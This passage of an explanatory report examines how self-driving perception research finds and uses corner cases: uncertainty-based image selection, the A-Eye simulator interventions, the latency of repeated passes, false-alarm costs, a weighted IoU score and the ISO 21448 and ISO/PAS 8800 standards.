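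More surprisingly, the network trained on fewer images beat the one trained on all of them. Leaving out easy images gives the hard ones more weight, which might help. But two training runs on identical data also differ somewhat by chance, and the paper doesn't say whether each round started from scratch or continued from the previous network. Continuing would have meant more training in total. The experiment suggests that a team can skip 6,000 NuImages pictures without obvious harm, but it is weak evidence that uncertainty was needed to choose which ones to skip.

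The MaskAL study, from outside driving, gives some support for using the flags to choose training data. It used dropout to choose training images for Mask R-CNN and reduced the labelling effort, but its images showed broccoli, which varies much less than traffic.

The rule also skips images in which the network misses a pedestrian but gets everything else right, because it responds only to the three corner-case categories. This did little harm while the rule kept 87% of the images, but a stricter rule would skip more such images, and the network might keep missing the same kind of pedestrian. Adding some randomly chosen images to each round would be an easy precaution.

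### Human interventions in a simulator

In *A-Eye*, Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk (2022) used human judgement instead of uncertainty to find corner cases. Two people shared control of a car in the driving simulator CARLA. One drove while seeing only the output of a semantic segmentation network. The other saw the original picture and took over when the situation became dangerous. Each intervention saved the previous three seconds as 30 images.

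To get failures quickly, they stopped training the network after only five passes through the data. Interventions then occurred every 3.34 kilometres on average. By comparison, the California accident reports they cite give about 67,600 kilometres per accident for automated vehicles.

Kowol (2023) explains in *Improving Neural Networks for Automated Driving using Corner Cases and Sensorfusion* that collecting such scenes on real roads would be expensive and dangerous, because someone would have to seek out hazards. The drawback of simulation is that streets look artificial and road users move unnaturally. A program can instead use uncertainty to search recordings of ordinary driving for these scenes, without anyone provoking a near miss.

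For retraining, Kowol and colleagues chose 50 interventions that involved pedestrians. They replaced 1,500 of the 5,100 original training images with images from these scenes. Because this also increased the number of pedestrians in the data, they made a control set with about as many pedestrian pixels but no corner cases. They trained the network fully on each set and averaged the results over five experiments. The test images came from 21 critical scenes and 21 ordinary ones.

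| Training images | Pedestrian IoU, critical scenes | Pedestrian IoU, ordinary scenes | Mean IoU of all classes, critical scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.0% | 49.4% | 69.5% |
| More pedestrians | 54.0% | 55.9% | 69.1% |
| Corner cases | 56.8% | 53.8% | 71.7% |

Adding corner cases to the training data raised the pedestrian IoU in critical scenes by 10.8 points, but adding ordinary pedestrians raised it by 8.0, so the corner cases themselves contributed about 3 points. In ordinary scenes, they did 2 points worse than the control. The paper's text says that extra pedestrians brought no benefit and that corner cases brought a gain of 2.19%, but those statements match the mean over all classes, not the pedestrian scores.

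The Kassel experiment would have needed a similar control. An image with many objects has more chances to get a flag, so the selected images probably contained more objects than the rejected ones. Any advantage might come from the extra objects rather than their difficulty.

The same two people then drove with the three fully trained networks, without knowing which was which. The network trained on corner cases averaged 13.8 kilometres between interventions, compared with 7.7 for the original and 7.5 for the control. However, these averages are based on few interventions. The corner-case network needed 11 in 153 kilometres and the original network 13 in 121. If both had needed interventions equally often per kilometre, the corner-case network would have had about 13 of the 24, so a difference this small could easily be chance.

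### The time that repeated passes take

Computing time grows with the number of passes, so the time per pass matters a great deal for a car. Kowol and colleagues needed a network fast enough for driving and chose Fast-SCNN, which has a published speed of 123.5 images per second on Cityscapes, or 8.1 milliseconds per image. But Fast-SCNN does only semantic segmentation. For Mask R-CNN, He and colleagues reported about five images per second on 2017 hardware. The table shows each network's delay if the passes run one after another, and how far a car travels in that time at 50 km/h.

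| Passes | Fast-SCNN | Distance | Mask R-CNN (2017) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 s | 0.1 m | 0.2 s | 2.8 m |
| 10 | 0.08 s | 1.1 m | 2 s | 28 m |
| 100 | 0.81 s | 11 m | 20 s | 278 m |

A camera that takes ten images per second leaves 0.1 seconds to process each one. That is enough for 12 passes of Fast-SCNN, with almost no time left to cluster the results or plan a response. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 27 metres to stop, assuming a one-second reaction time. A hundred passes of Fast-SCNN would take up four-fifths of that second. At Mask R-CNN's 2017 speed, the car would reach an obstacle 27 metres away before ten passes finished.

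Newer hardware shortens all these times, and developers can avoid some of the repetition. If dropout acts only in the later parts of the network, the backbone produces the same feature map in every pass, so it needs to run only once. If the backbone accounts for 60% of the computation, ten passes then take 4.6 times as long as one, instead of ten. Running the passes in parallel on several processors also reduces the delay, but increases cost and power consumption.

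Evidential networks need only one pass, and Schmidt and colleagues describe the extra computation in Prior2Former as negligible. But separating unknown objects still requires clustering the uncertain pixels afterwards. The single pass seems more practical for a moving car, even though evidential uncertainty is harder to interpret.

The delay hardly matters for data selection. At the 2017 speed, ten passes over 45,000 images would take one processor about 25 hours, and 100 passes would take about ten days.

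### Possible responses in a car

The least disruptive response to a flag is to save the images for later labelling. A car could also slow down, leave more room around an object or rely more on its other sensors. The best choice depends on the type of uncertainty. A car should leave more room when it is unclear where a truck ends, but usually doesn't need to when only the truck's class is uncertain. The individual criteria are therefore more useful to a planner than a single alarm.

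A more drastic response is to give up automated driving. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) is a standard for hazards that arise even when nothing in the car is broken. Its term "fallback" covers the response to a failure or to a detected weakness of the system. A person or an automated system takes over the driving, or the car enters a "minimal risk condition", for example by stopping at the roadside. The driver is responsible for the fallback up to Level 2, a user who is ready to take over at Level 3, and the system itself from Level 4.

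A car at 50 km/h reaches a deer 40 metres ahead in 2.9 seconds, and Breitenstein and colleagues assume a person needs 2.5 seconds to perceive and react. Handing control to a person therefore suits lasting conditions such as fog better than single objects.

In fog, a car might also switch to another network, though it would still have to recognise the fog. In *survAIval*, Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk (2023) used simulated drives of 600 seconds to compare specialised networks for rain, fog and night with one network trained for all conditions. They conclude that specialised networks can perform well and reduce training effort.

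### The price of false alarms

In one example from ISO (2022), an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway. The car behind may not be able to stop in time, so a false alarm can cause an accident.

Even a low error rate produces many false alarms. With nine objects per image and ten images per second, a detector makes 324,000 judgements an hour. If it wrongly flags 1% of them, it raises about one false alarm every second. Even if it wrongly flagged only one in a million, it would raise a false alarm about every three hours. The Kassel classifier failed to recognise 30% of true positives, so its flags could not be allowed to trigger the brakes.

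Alarms tend to come in bunches, because consecutive images are similar. A car could ignore any flag that lasts less than half a second, which would filter out brief errors. But the car would travel another 7 metres while it waited, and a road sign that resembles a vehicle may look like one in every image.

How certain a car should be before it responds depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. If $C_F$ is the cost of an unnecessary response and $C_M$ the cost of failing to respond to a real danger, responding is worthwhile when the probability of danger $p$ satisfies

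$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If failing to respond to danger is 99 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake when the probability of danger, $p$, exceeds 1%. Slowing down slightly is less harmful than braking hard, so it makes sense at a lower probability. However, a network's uncertainty does not measure $p$, since the network can be uncertain even about the harmless border between two parked bicycles.

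### Scoring the relevance of errors

For their 2023 paper, Breitenstein and colleagues developed a score that gives some errors more weight than others. Ordinary IoU treats every wrong pixel alike, whether it belongs to a pedestrian in front of the car or to a distant tree. Their version multiplies each wrong pixel $i$ by a weight $w(i)$:

$$\text{IoU}_w = \frac{TP}{TP + \sum_{i \in \text{errors}} w(i)}$$

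Here $TP$ is the number of correct pixels of a class. With 600 correct and 400 wrong pixels, the ordinary IoU is 0.60. Weighting every error by 2 lowers the score to 0.43, and weighting every error by 0.5 raises it to 0.75.

The weight combines five criteria:

- Crowding: how many pixels around this one belong to pedestrians or riders.
- Confidence: a low softmax score increases the weight.
- Location: a class in an unusual part of the image, compared with the training data, increases the weight.
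- Time to collision: closer pixels count more, with a critical distance of up to 60 metres.
- Type of mistake: labelling a person as road counts most, and labelling a car as road comes next, based on the injuries that could follow.

Uncertainty is only one of the five criteria, and it can lower the weight of a potentially fatal mistake, such as a network labeling a pedestrian "road" with a confidence score of 0.99. The other four criteria then have to compensate. The time to collision is also a crude measure. Its calculation always assumes a speed of 50 km/h, so a parked car and an oncoming one at the same distance get the same value.

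Breitenstein and colleagues tested the score with a semantic segmentation network on Cityscapes. On the ordinary validation images, weighting hardly changed the mean IoU (80.2% before and 80.4% after). They also picked three images by hand for each of six types of corner case. Across all of these images, weighting lowered the mean IoU from 74.1% to 72.3%, which suggests that the errors are in places that matter.

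| Type of corner case | Mean IoU | Weighted mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, such as motion blur | 79.5% | 79.0% |
| Physical, such as overexposure | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| Domain | 54.1% | 49.0% |
| Unfamiliar object | 80.1% | 80.5% |
| Known objects in unusual numbers | 78.0% | 75.7% |
| Known object in an unusual place | 76.2% | 74.9% |

By this measure, changes of domain matter most and unfamiliar objects hardly matter. With only three images per type, this order could easily change. One image with unfamiliar objects, a crowded scene with a dog and a pushchair, lost 3.6 points even though its group's score rose.

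In another test, the researchers replaced part of a person in the network's output with road. The image's mean IoU was then 60.7%, close to the single-image average of 61.5%, so it did not reveal the error. The weighted score was 56.0%. The paper does not give the weighted score before the change, so the erased person may account for only part of the difference between the two scores.

The method needs labels to find the pixels the network got wrong, so it cannot be used in a moving car or to choose which unlabelled images to label. It can help a team decide which known errors to fix first. Parts of it could still be useful on the road, since confidence and location depend only on the network's prediction, and lidar can measure distance.

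### What safety standards ask for

ISO 21448 applies to driver assistance and automation from Level 1 to Level 5. It treats a car's inability to perceive its surroundings correctly as a possible cause of hazards, separate from the hardware and software faults that ISO 26262 covers. A Mask R-CNN that works as built but overlooks a pedestrian would therefore fall under ISO 21448.

The standard's measures for reducing such risks include restricting what the system may do and handing over control. A manufacturer might disable automated driving in thick fog. The 2022 edition added a clause on what happens after customers start using the system, and ISO gives monitoring incidents in the field as an example. Uncertainty flags could support both kinds of measure. The standard's bibliography lists Kendall and Gal's paper on uncertainty, but its scope does not single out any method for estimating uncertainty.

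ISO's newer *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers risks from inadequate outputs of AI components, mainly those based on machine learning. It does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, so manufacturers presumably have to justify their own choice between dropout and an evidential network. It has sections on safety requirements for managing uncertainty and on collecting data in the field. It also groups retraining with renewed validation, approval and deployment, so after a network is retrained on flagged images, its flags need checking again too. ISO currently lists both this document and the older one as due for revision.

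### From recordings to real traffic

Porsche's search for corner cases and the selection of images for NuImages both used real driving data, but finding a scene worth recording is much easier than responding to it safely.

None of the experiments described here tested a car that acts on uncertainty flags in real traffic. Heidecker and colleagues used recorded images, Kowol and colleagues used a simulator with human drivers, and Breitenstein and colleagues scored labelled photographs. Their results therefore can't show how often such a car would slow down unnecessarily, or how many collisions it would avoid.
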